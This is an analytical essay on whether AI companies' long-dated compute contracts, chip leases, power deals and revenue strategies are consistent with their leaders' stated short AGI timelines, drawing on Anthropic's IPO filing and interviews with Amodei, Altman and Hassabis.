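# Why long-horizon corporate investment may be rational even under short AGI timelines

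## What does a company's spending say about when it expects AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Alphabet's Google DeepMind. Their leaders often publicly discuss when it will arrive. A person's timeline is a probability distribution over that date, and a short timeline puts most of the probability within about five years.

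Some of what AI companies spend is long-horizon investment, meaning that its return depends on years after the date when the company's own leader expects AGI. AI models need compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run them. A data centre takes a year or two to build and more years to earn back its cost, and some compute contracts run for a decade. The companies also hire sales staff, launch consumer products and seek stock-market investors. Critics see a contradiction and conclude that the leaders do not believe their own forecasts.

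The critics' inference is a version of what economists call revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in the 1930s as a way to learn what people want from what they choose rather than what they say. But a choice depends on both wants and beliefs. A man carrying an umbrella may expect rain, or he may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. Inferring a company's beliefs from its budget therefore requires an assumption about how much the company values each outcome, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

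### What the leaders have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means something more capable than AGI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use every interface available to a remote worker, and can work alone for hours, days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote in January 2026 that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

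A month later, Amodei gave numbers in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked why he thought the date was one year away and not ten. Amodei put 90% on the "country of geniuses" arriving within ten years (later in the conversation he said 95% or 99%). He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, maybe one to three. On a generous reading, that puts half the probability by early 2029 and up to a tenth after early 2036. This is a short timeline, but it leaves a good deal of probability on years in which a ten-year contract would still be running in a fairly ordinary world.

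His later statements have not pushed the date back. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed link between more compute and more capable models, held for "only a year or two longer". In September he judged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and he asked the industry to slow down. He repeated the call in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes AI as passing human abilities "in domain after domain". These appeals complicate the test a little, because someone trying to give the world an extra year or two has a reason to plan for a later date than the trend alone would suggest.

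OpenAI has set target dates for automating AI research, a narrower goal than AGI. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal and was making strong progress towards the automated researcher, which is meant to work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. A plan that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published that June was less definite. According to *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, they thought that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a considerable share of the research alongside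 OpenAI's staff. None of these statements gives a probability or a date for AGI. Someone could expect OpenAI to meet its target on time and still think that AI able to do nearly all intellectual work was many years off, although OpenAI hopes that the automated researcher will speed up later progress.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, used to give a longer timeline for AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could still be five to ten years away, that by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030 or sooner, and that in October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He proposes a hard test, described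 in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), of whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

So both the date of a statement and its threshold matter. A ten-year investment that Alphabet approved in December 2025 would have fitted Hassabis's view at the time, and it looks odd only when compared with what he said in October 2026. People confuse thresholds just as easily. Amodei complained to Patel that people took his forecast that AI would write 90% of lines of code to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers.

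### Three readings of the same companies

The most familiar form of the test is based on the companies' ordinary business activities. They sell subscriptions and advertising, build tools for corporate customers, and hire salespeople. The argument is that leaders who really expected machines to take over nearly all intellectual work in two years would not bother with any of this, so they must expect a normal future.

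*Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 post, applies this reasoning to investors. At the time, OpenAI was valued at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that promised to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, at $32 billion. If all three had a similar chance of building a technology worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars, their valuations should have been close. OpenAI's was about eight times Safe Superintelligence's, which the post attributes to investors paying for OpenAI's chance of becoming the next Alphabet or Meta.

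The argument depends heavily on the "similar shot", which nobody has measured. Still, if AGI were worth $100 trillion to whoever built it, the $32 billion price would correspond to about a one in 3,000 chance of success. Either the investors thought success extremely unlikely or they did not expect to keep much of the value, and we can't tell which from the price alone. The post also weakens the inference from products to leaders' beliefs. It predicts that investors who want profits will force companies to put less into the race for AGI and more into things that sell, so a company's products may reflect what its shareholders believe instead.

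Patel makes a second form of the argument, that Anthropic buys too little compute for what Amodei claims to believe. The world pays people about $50 trillion a year in wages, so a data centre full of Nobel-level workers would be worth trillions. Even at the slow end of Amodei's range, Patel thought Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. He told Amodei that his caution seemed compatible with believing AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars of value. Amodei rejected this, mainly because buying a year too early could bankrupt the company. Patel's form is the sharpest of the three because it uses Amodei's own dates to work out how much compute Anthropic should buy.

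The investor David Cahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, reasons in the opposite direction. Writing in 2025, when companies were talking about 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres, he argued that only AGI could justify investment on that scale, so AGI had to be the objective. He imagined a "market-implied" probability of AGI, inferred from total capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres), and compared it with a "science-implied" probability from researchers. He thought the first was rising while the second fell. His argument was about the AI laboratories, Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly seeking wider adoption of existing models.

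His remarks about the researchers are out of date, at least about Hassabis, but the inference from sheer size doesn't depend on them and can be roughly checked. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year, and 250 gigawatts $2.5 trillion to $3.75 trillion. A reader who commented under Cahn's essay thought AI well short of AGI could pay for this. He assumed, rather arbitrarily by his own account, that such AI would cut the world's $55 trillion wage bill by 1% and raise its $110 trillion output by 3%, which comes to about $3.85 trillion a year.

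That sum is a gain to the whole economy, however, and the companies that sell AI would keep only part of it:

| Data centres | Yearly cost | Share of the $3.85 trillion that sellers must keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 gigawatts | $1–1.5 trillion | 26–39% |
| 250 gigawatts | $2.5–3.75 trillion | 65–97% |

Keeping a quarter would be ambitious, and no one would plan on keeping nearly everything, at least on these guesses about how useful ordinary AI will be. Cahn's inference is therefore strong at the top of his range, but at the bottom it depends on how useful one expects ordinary AI to be. The spending is also better evidence of what companies are aiming for than of how likely they think they are to succeed. A company that saw a 20% chance of AGI might still build for it if the prize were large enough.

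The first and third forms draw opposite conclusions from the same companies. OpenAI sells subscriptions, so it must expect a normal future; OpenAI wants enormous data centres, so it must expect AGI. Patel and Cahn collide as well. Amodei's rough projection for the whole industry was about 300 gigawatts in 2029, which is more than the figure that Cahn thought only AGI could justify, and Patel still found Anthropic's own plans too timid. (One can hold both views by separating the industry from the firm, but then neither total says much about what a particular chief executive believes.)

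### How much an action can prove

To get anywhere, one has to say how likely the action would be under each belief. Suppose that an observer is evenly split on whether a leader believes his own timeline, and then sees the company sign a large contract for compute. Suppose also that a believer would sign with probability 0.8 and a disbeliever with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule the observer's new credence that the leader believes is

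(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.4 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53.

The contract might be worth tens of billions of dollars, but it has raised the observer's credence by only three percentage points. The update depends on the ratio between the probabilities that a believer and a disbeliever would sign, here 8 to 7, and not on the contract's value. If a disbeliever would have signed with probability only 0.1, the same observation would have raised the credence to 89%.

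More examples help less than one might hope. Five independent actions, each with a ratio of 8 to 7, would bring the observer's probability to about 66%. But a company's contracts, product launches and hiring usually follow from one business plan, so five of them may provide little more information than one.

Calling a company's spending incoherent with its leader's stated AGI timeline is a much stronger criticism than calling it weak evidence that the leader doesn't believe the timeline. To show incoherence, a critic has to accept the leader's stated probabilities and show that, whatever values a sensible company might put on each outcome, some available alternative does better.

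A product might cost $1 billion to build and become worthless if AGI arrives within three years. With Amodei's 50/50 hunch, it is worth building if it would bring in more than $2 billion in the other half of cases, leaving aside interest and other uses of the money. That is a plausible hope for a software product. If he had said 99%, the product would have to bring in more than $100 billion in the remaining 1% of cases. These leaders hedge their forecasts, and the more probability they leave on later dates, the more ordinary business they can do without contradicting themselves.

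The word "reasonable" excludes payoffs that a defender makes up afterwards to fit the action, and payoffs that conflict with the company's other choices. Without these limits, everyone would meet the standard. It is still easy to meet, and meeting it doesn't prove honesty. A leader who privately expects AGI in 2050 but says 2028 to raise money could meet it with every contract he signs.

That leader would be insincere, which is one of three faults that critics tend to confuse. Companies and their leaders certainly have motives for insincerity. 新智元 points out that OpenAI published its June plan on the day it confidentially filed a draft for a stock-market listing, and that the company habitually pairs big corporate steps with grand narratives. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged intending some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology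 more seriously. Admitting to that emphasis is far from saying that he doesn't believe his dates.

Inconsistency is a different fault from insincerity, and probably a more common one. A leader can sincerely expect AGI in two years without considering what that means for the office lease or the five-year sales plan. His stated timeline is then honest, but his budget is a mistake given what he believes.

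A company's spending may also differ from what its chief executive's public AGI timeline would suggest because finance departments, boards, lenders and shareholders shape the budget, and they may hold quite different timelines. Exame reports that a change of role in August 2026 took Hassabis out of the daily running of DeepMind, so it would be strange to treat Alphabet's data-centre budget as a measure of his beliefs. If the people who set a budget compromise, it can match nobody's timeline without anyone having lied or reasoned badly.

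Defenders of the companies answer the critics with five reasons why a company that expects AGI soon would spend much like one that doesn't, which pushes the ratio in the calculation above towards one. First, compute is so expensive that a company trying to reach AGI needs ordinary revenue to pay for it. Second, competitors force the spending, because a company that holds back loses its place whatever it believes about the date. Third, AGI may spread slowly through the economy, so that customers keep buying ordinary products for years after the technology exists, and most of the money also comes in years after. Fourth, data centres and other capital may keep much of their value after AGI, which would make them sensible to own when it arrives. Fifth, nobody knows the date, so companies hedge by spending something in case AGI comes later than they expect.

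## How long are the companies' commitments, and who bears the loss?

The five replies are needed only if companies have actually committed money beyond the dates their leaders give for AGI. Anthropic offers the most detailed evidence, because it had to describe its contracts in a prospectus before selling shares to investors. It filed the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The shares began trading on 19 November, as Euronews reported in *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

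The October version left the total blank, so journalists added up the individual deals and got about $800 billion. In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals without a fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

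Amodei's hunch is that there are roughly even odds of powerful AI by early 2029. If the money due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 is spread evenly over those months, about three quarters of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments will come due after February 2029, which makes this a long-horizon investment. But the yearly burden is lighter later on. The $449 billion due from 2031 to 2045 averages about $30 billion a year, less than half of what Anthropic owes in the first year.

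### Chips

Anthropic leases many of its chips under a deal with Broadcom, a chip company that helps design Google's AI processors (TPUs). The leases run for five years, and the rent comes to about $161.2 billion before interest. Neither side can cancel except after a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

For part of this equipment, the order in which companies would bear losses is unusually clear. On 26 October 2026 the investment firm Blackstone and three banks announced that a new company would raise $63 billion, buy Broadcom chips and networking gear, and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) explains what happens if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders can first pursue Anthropic's parent company, which has guaranteed the rent. If that fails and the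 racks of chips are sold for less than 72.5% of the amount still owed on the lease, Broadcom must pay the difference.

Suppose Anthropic defaults while still owing $100. If the racks sell for $75, Broadcom pays nothing. If they sell for $60, it pays $12.50, and if they sell for $30, it pays $42.50. These payments protect the senior lenders. Blackstone's funds hold $9 billion of the junior debt, which yields more than 10% a year because it ranks behind the senior loans and Broadcom hasn't promised to cover its losses.

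Broadcom estimates that it could owe as much as $43 billion. It had already given a backstop of up to $29 billion on an earlier Anthropic deal, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026), and the credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that several such transactions in a short time would increase the risk. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can also issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. A collapse in demand for Claude would therefore hurt Broadcom through both deals and through any notes it held.

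How much anyone loses depends on what a used rack is worth. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, compares AI chips to Spirit Airlines' planes, which went to other carriers after the airline stopped flying in May 2026. He thinks lenders underestimate the chance of finding a second customer. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA is more cautious about TPUs, because fewer customers can use them than can use Nvidia's chips. The airline comparison is also imperfect because Spirit failed while other airlines were still flying, whereas a slump deep enough to make Anthropic fail would probably put many other racks on the market too.

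Even without a slump, people disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, so $100 billion of chips costs $16.7 billion a year over six years but $33.3 billion a year over three. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of some of its servers to five and a half years. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its own from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster.

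The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that Nvidia's products had a cycle of two to three years. He estimated that the largest cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciated the chips over four to six years because they used them for that long, and that chips from 2020 were still running at high utilisation. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, called useful lives an open question in a post that Observer quoted in *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025).

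Burry and Nvidia could both be right about the hardware, since a chip can work for six years and still earn most of its money in the first three. When judging whether a purchase fits a short timeline, the timing of those earnings matters more than how long the chip works. A chip that goes into service in late 2026 and pays for itself by late 2029 depends little on what happens in the 2030s, so someone with Amodei's views could reasonably buy it. If Burry is right, the companies' profits are worse than they look, but their capital expenditure is easier to reconcile with a short timeline.

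This helps only a company that owns its chips and can stop buying more. A short useful life doesn't shorten Anthropic's leases. Anthropic will owe rent into 2032 on racks that arrive in 2027, even if nobody wants to run a model on them by then.

### Buildings

A data centre's shell (the building with its cooling and power connections) can last for decades and house several generations of chips. A company that leases the shell can commit to only part of that lifespan and leave the risk for the remaining years to its landlord.

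In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build a $27 billion campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend, but Meta also gave a guarantee covering the first 16 years. If Meta leaves during those years and the campus is then worth too little, it owes the venture a payment up to a fixed cap. Meta's commitment could therefore last four years or 16, depending on the value of the campus. Meta bears the loss up to the cap, and the venture's owners, including Meta, bear the rest.

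Anthropic is developing its own version, Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners supply the property and power and run the site, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic's agreements last between one and 20 years. The 20-year agreements probably explain why its commitments stretch to 2045, since none of its contracts with a named supplier appears to run past 2036. The larger named contracts, listed in the table below, add up to about $644 billion. That leaves at least $250 billion of the $900.9 billion for other deals, so outsiders know least about a large part of Anthropic's longest-dated spending.

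### Compute contracts

A compute commitment is a contract that obliges a company to pay for computing capacity over future years, usually on machines the supplier owns. Most of the terms below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The higher Google figure comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which takes it from the 2 November amendment. Broadcom's chip leases are included for comparison.

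| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
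| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

The Amazon contract seems to conflict most clearly with a short timeline. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year, and pay any shortfall. But the minimum is set in dollars, and Anthropic doesn't split it by type of chip. Amazon therefore seems to carry much of the risk that today's chips will become outdated quickly, while Anthropic carries the risk that it will no longer need Amazon's cloud services.

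Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has a contract with a slightly larger headline figure that binds Anthropic far less. Anthropic expects to have the full capacity in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March, it would pay for seven months at the full rate, or about $22 billion, which is less than a fifth of $120.5 billion. (SpaceXAI can cancel too. It trains its own models and may want the chips back.)

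Most of the other commitments are much harder to get out of. In an earlier confidential draft of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that about 80% of the $518 billion in spending it covered was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Many of Anthropic's contracts, by contrast, let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, and about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. It has now promised its suppliers and landlords more than 80 times that amount.

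Some of the capacity would remain useful if customers left. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Because Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool, it could move more machines to research, but that wouldn't bring in money to pay for them.

As long as Anthropic stays solvent, its shareholders bear the cost of unused capacity. If it became insolvent, its suppliers would be left with data centres built for a customer that can't pay. Amazon and Google would also lose as shareholders, since each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The minimum payments would be worth least to suppliers in a crash, though they look safest while Anthropic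 is doing well.

OpenAI's filing is still confidential, so outsiders know its plans mostly from leaked investor presentations. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI's target for compute spending rose by more than 40%, from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July. The new target covers compute and infrastructure to the end of 2030, an average of about $171 billion a year. OpenAI can cut this forecast, though some of the spending is under contract, including a five-year, $300 billion deal with the software and cloud company Oracle.

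OpenAI also expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Outside investors and lenders would have to cover that gap, and they could lose much of that money if the customers don't appear. But a forecast that stops in 2030 is little evidence of whether OpenAI expects an ordinary world in 2035. On length alone, Anthropic's commitments are harder to reconcile with a belief in short timelines.

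### Electricity

Power contracts tend to be among the companies' longest commitments. In September 2024 Microsoft, which runs very large cloud data centres, agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor's owner, Constellation Energy, had closed it in 2019 because it was losing money. Constellation expected to spend about $1.6 billion on restarting the 835-megawatt reactor, and it needed a customer who would commit for long enough to make the spending worthwhile.

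A 20-year electricity contract puts less money at risk than its length suggests. A gigawatt of data centres running all year uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $100 each, the electricity costs about $0.9 billion, or 6% to 9% of the $10 billion to $15 billion a year that Amodei gave Patel as the full cost of a gigawatt. Other customers on the grid can also use the power, so if Microsoft no longer needed it, the loss would be roughly the difference between the contract price and the market price. If that difference were $20 per megawatt-hour, the loss would be at most $146 million a year for the whole reactor.

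The 20-year power contract is a weak test of short timelines. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has openly doubted that a company's declaration that it has reached AGI means much, so one would expect such a contract from him.

Less is public about Anthropic's power contracts. The *Financial Times* reported a $3.4 billion commitment for gas-fired generators, but Reuters could not verify it, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, it was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

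If a data centre fails, households and other businesses may end up paying for power lines it no longer needs, unless a promise or a rule protects them. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator tried to prevent this by requiring new large data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

### Who chooses the length?

A data-centre company that accepts AEP Ohio's terms may have no view about the late 2030s. The regulator set the 12-year term to protect other customers, and the company accepted it to get electricity. Constellation similarly wanted a long contract because it had a reactor to restart.

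Suppliers of scarce computing capacity can similarly demand long commitments from AI companies in exchange for access, as Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out. Lenders add to the pressure, since suppliers can borrow against a building or a rack of chips much more easily when a paying tenant has signed a lease. The length of a contract therefore partly reflects the length of the supplier's loan and what the lender thinks the equipment will be worth when the loan ends.

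AI companies can avoid long contracts by paying more. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and it told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year terms. It cited this as one of the main reasons for its operating loss that quarter.

A long contract reveals more about the buyer's expectations at some premiums for short-term capacity than at others. Suppose a seven-year contract costs $1 billion a year, or $7 billion in total, and the buyer thinks it equally likely that it will need the capacity for three years or for seven, an average of five. Ignoring interest and assuming unneeded capacity is worthless, the long contract is cheaper on average if short-term capacity costs more than $1.4 billion a year, a premium of 40%. A buyer certain of needing only three years would sign only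 if the premium exceeded 133%. Signing would therefore distinguish the two buyers at a premium of 60%, but not at 150%, when both would sign, or at 20%, when neither would.

Anthropic hasn't published its premium, so we can't tell from its long contracts which of the two it resembles. The contracts are evidence against Anthropic being nearly certain that compute will be useless after 2029, because a company that believed this would sign until 2036 only if it faced an enormous premium. But Amodei has never claimed to be nearly certain, nor has he said that compute will become useless.

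The contracts also don't show that the lenders expect a normal future. A senior lender to the Broadcom leases may care more about Broadcom's guarantee than about Claude's prospects in 2031. Blackstone's junior position is more informative, because its funds have no such guarantee and still took $9 billion of the risk. But in November 2026 the Bank of England said that some private credit funds wanted to sell part of their AI and data-centre holdings because they had so much money in the sector.

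### A contract that named AGI

Almost no commercial contracts include terms for the arrival of AGI, but the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used to. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for, among other things, a licence that covered only its pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial threshold of about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors.

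The clause made Microsoft's licence worth less the sooner AGI came. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. A lot of money depended on the meaning of "AGI", which experts define in different ways.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts, rather than OpenAI's board, would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed that AGI existed. AGI would therefore still end the payments, but it would no longer end Microsoft's access to the models.

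OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again in April 2026, so that its terms depend on calendar dates rather than on AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments now run until 2030 whatever progress its technology makes, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive.

OpenAI's agreement to give up the clause doesn't show that the two companies had stopped expecting AGI before 2030. If they had, the clause would have been worth little to OpenAI and easy to give up. But OpenAI might also have thought AGI likely and traded the clause for the cap and the freedom to license its technology to others. Both companies also had a good reason to prefer a date to arguing before a panel about whether a machine was generally intelligent. The earlier versions are better evidence of what the companies expected, because they show that both once thought AGI likely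 enough, and important enough, to write into a contract.

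## Do AI companies need ordinary revenue to pay for compute?

At a live event in the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. Altman answered that OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no idea how it might generate any. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". When the audience laughed, Altman said he really believed it. Merchant, who describes the exchange in a history of OpenAI's business model for the AI Now Institute, sees no reason to doubt that he meant it.

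OpenAI now sells subscriptions, corporate software and advertising. Its leaders may still expect AGI to solve the company's money problem, as they did in 2019, but now face a much larger compute bill. A critic could instead conclude that they have lost faith, since a company with that expectation wouldn't need to sell adverts.

The cost of training rises steeply from one model to the next. Amodei gave Patel an example with made-up numbers. A model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But this year the company is also spending $10 billion to train the next model, which leaves it $7 billion short, and outside investors have to supply the difference. They can't easily check how close a laboratory is to AGI, and many don't expect it soon, so they look at sales. So a product that AGI would make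 pointless can still be worth building, because its sales, and the investment they attract, pay for the training that leads to AGI.

Investors seem to judge the companies this way. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that, before Anthropic's shares were listed, the investment bank William Blair called them relatively cheap at seven to eight times expected 2027 revenue, compared with about eleven times for similar companies. An analyst could make the same calculation for any fast-growing software company, and it doesn't explicitly include the probability of AGI.

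Safe Superintelligence is a partial counterexample, since investors valued it at $32 billion when it had no sales. But that valuation is less than half of what Anthropic owes under its contracts in the year to September 2027 alone. Investors will fund a research laboratory without customers, though they haven't yet done so on the scale the largest companies now need.

Merchant attributes the change at OpenAI partly to interest rates. In the 2010s, rates were so low that investors readily backed start-ups with grand aims and no business plan. By the time ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, funding was harder to get and OpenAI's compute costs were growing. Merchant thinks that OpenAI and its rivals improvised their business models to exploit ChatGPT's popularity, pay for compute and satisfy investors.

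He also thinks that AGI became a marketing device for attracting investors, customers and staff. If so, talk of AGI helps to pay for the products, though the products could also pay for the pursuit of AGI at the same company. Amodei kept warning about powerful AI while Anthropic's sales soared, which is slight evidence against the idea that such talk is only a substitute for revenue. However, he was also preparing to sell shares.

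### Why not spend everything on training?

Amodei described the economics of the industry to Patel with a second set of made-up numbers. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, and half to train new models. After paying for all the compute, it has a profit of $50 billion. (The model leaves out wages and other costs.)

The company has to order its compute before it knows how much customers will want, so demand determines how much is left for training. If each dollar of compute used for customers brings in $3, as in Amodei's example, the possible results look like this:

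| Demand | Compute for customers | Compute for training | Revenue | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As expected | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion profit |
| Strong | $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion profit |
| Weak | $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion loss |
| None | $0 | $100 billion | $0 | $100 billion loss |

Amodei concludes that a profit mostly means that the company underestimated demand, and a loss that it overestimated demand.

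More generally, suppose that a company uses a share *s* of its compute to serve customers and the rest for training, and that each dollar of compute used for customers brings in *r* dollars. Its profit per dollar of compute is *rs* − 1, which is positive when *s* is greater than 1/*r*. The gross margin on serving customers is 1 − 1/*r*, so the company makes a profit as long as the share of compute it uses for training is smaller than its gross margin. In Amodei's example the gross margin is two thirds, so the company breaks even when it uses two thirds of its compute for training.

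Anthropic's 2025 figures fit the rule. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of the company's projections that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for customers, and had $4.5 billion of revenue. Research and training took 60% of the compute spending and the gross margin was 40%, so under the rule the company should lose money. Its revenue was $2.3 billion less than its compute spending, and it spent another $2.9 billion on staff and everything else.

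The table's last row shows the result for a company that uses all its compute for training. Amodei said that companies avoid this because without revenue they couldn't raise money, sign compute deals or buy more compute the next year. To extend his numbers, suppose a company starts with $100 billion and can't borrow. If it spends everything on training, it does $100 billion of training in the first year and has nothing left for the second. If it splits its compute evenly between training and serving customers, it does only $50 billion of training in the first year but takes in $150 billion. If it splits that evenly in the second year, it does another $75 billion of training, for a total of $125 billion, and ends the year with $225 billion.

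So serving customers pays for more training over two years than using the same compute to train now, but less over one year. If a company were sure that AGI was less than a year away and that extra training would bring it, it should stop serving customers and train. A company that shares Amodei's hunch that AGI is one to three years away should usually keep selling. The calculation assumes that demand grows by half in a year and that the company can buy all the compute it wants. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that, but the supply of compute is a serious limit.

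### Would a believer take a profit?

Patel objected to Amodei's company still making $50 billion a year. Anthropic had told investors that it expected to be profitable from 2028, which might be the year the "country of geniuses" arrived. Patel thought a believer would reinvest in larger data centres at exactly that point. He argued that a company that takes a profit implies that others can do more with the money than it can.

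Amodei replied that training has diminishing returns. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Raising training's share of a $100 billion budget from 50% to 70% costs $20 billion and multiplies training compute by only 1.4, or about half a doubling. He thought the company might do better to spend the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring good engineers.

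Logarithmic returns are a better argument against extreme training budgets than for any particular budget. If the benefit of training rises with the logarithm of spending, the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to what the company already spends. A dollar added at $50 billion is worth a tenth as much as one added at $5 billion, but a dollar added at $70 billion is still worth 71% as much as one added at $50 billion. A stronger reason not to move that $20 billion from serving customers to training is that the company would lose $60 billion of revenue in Amodei's model.

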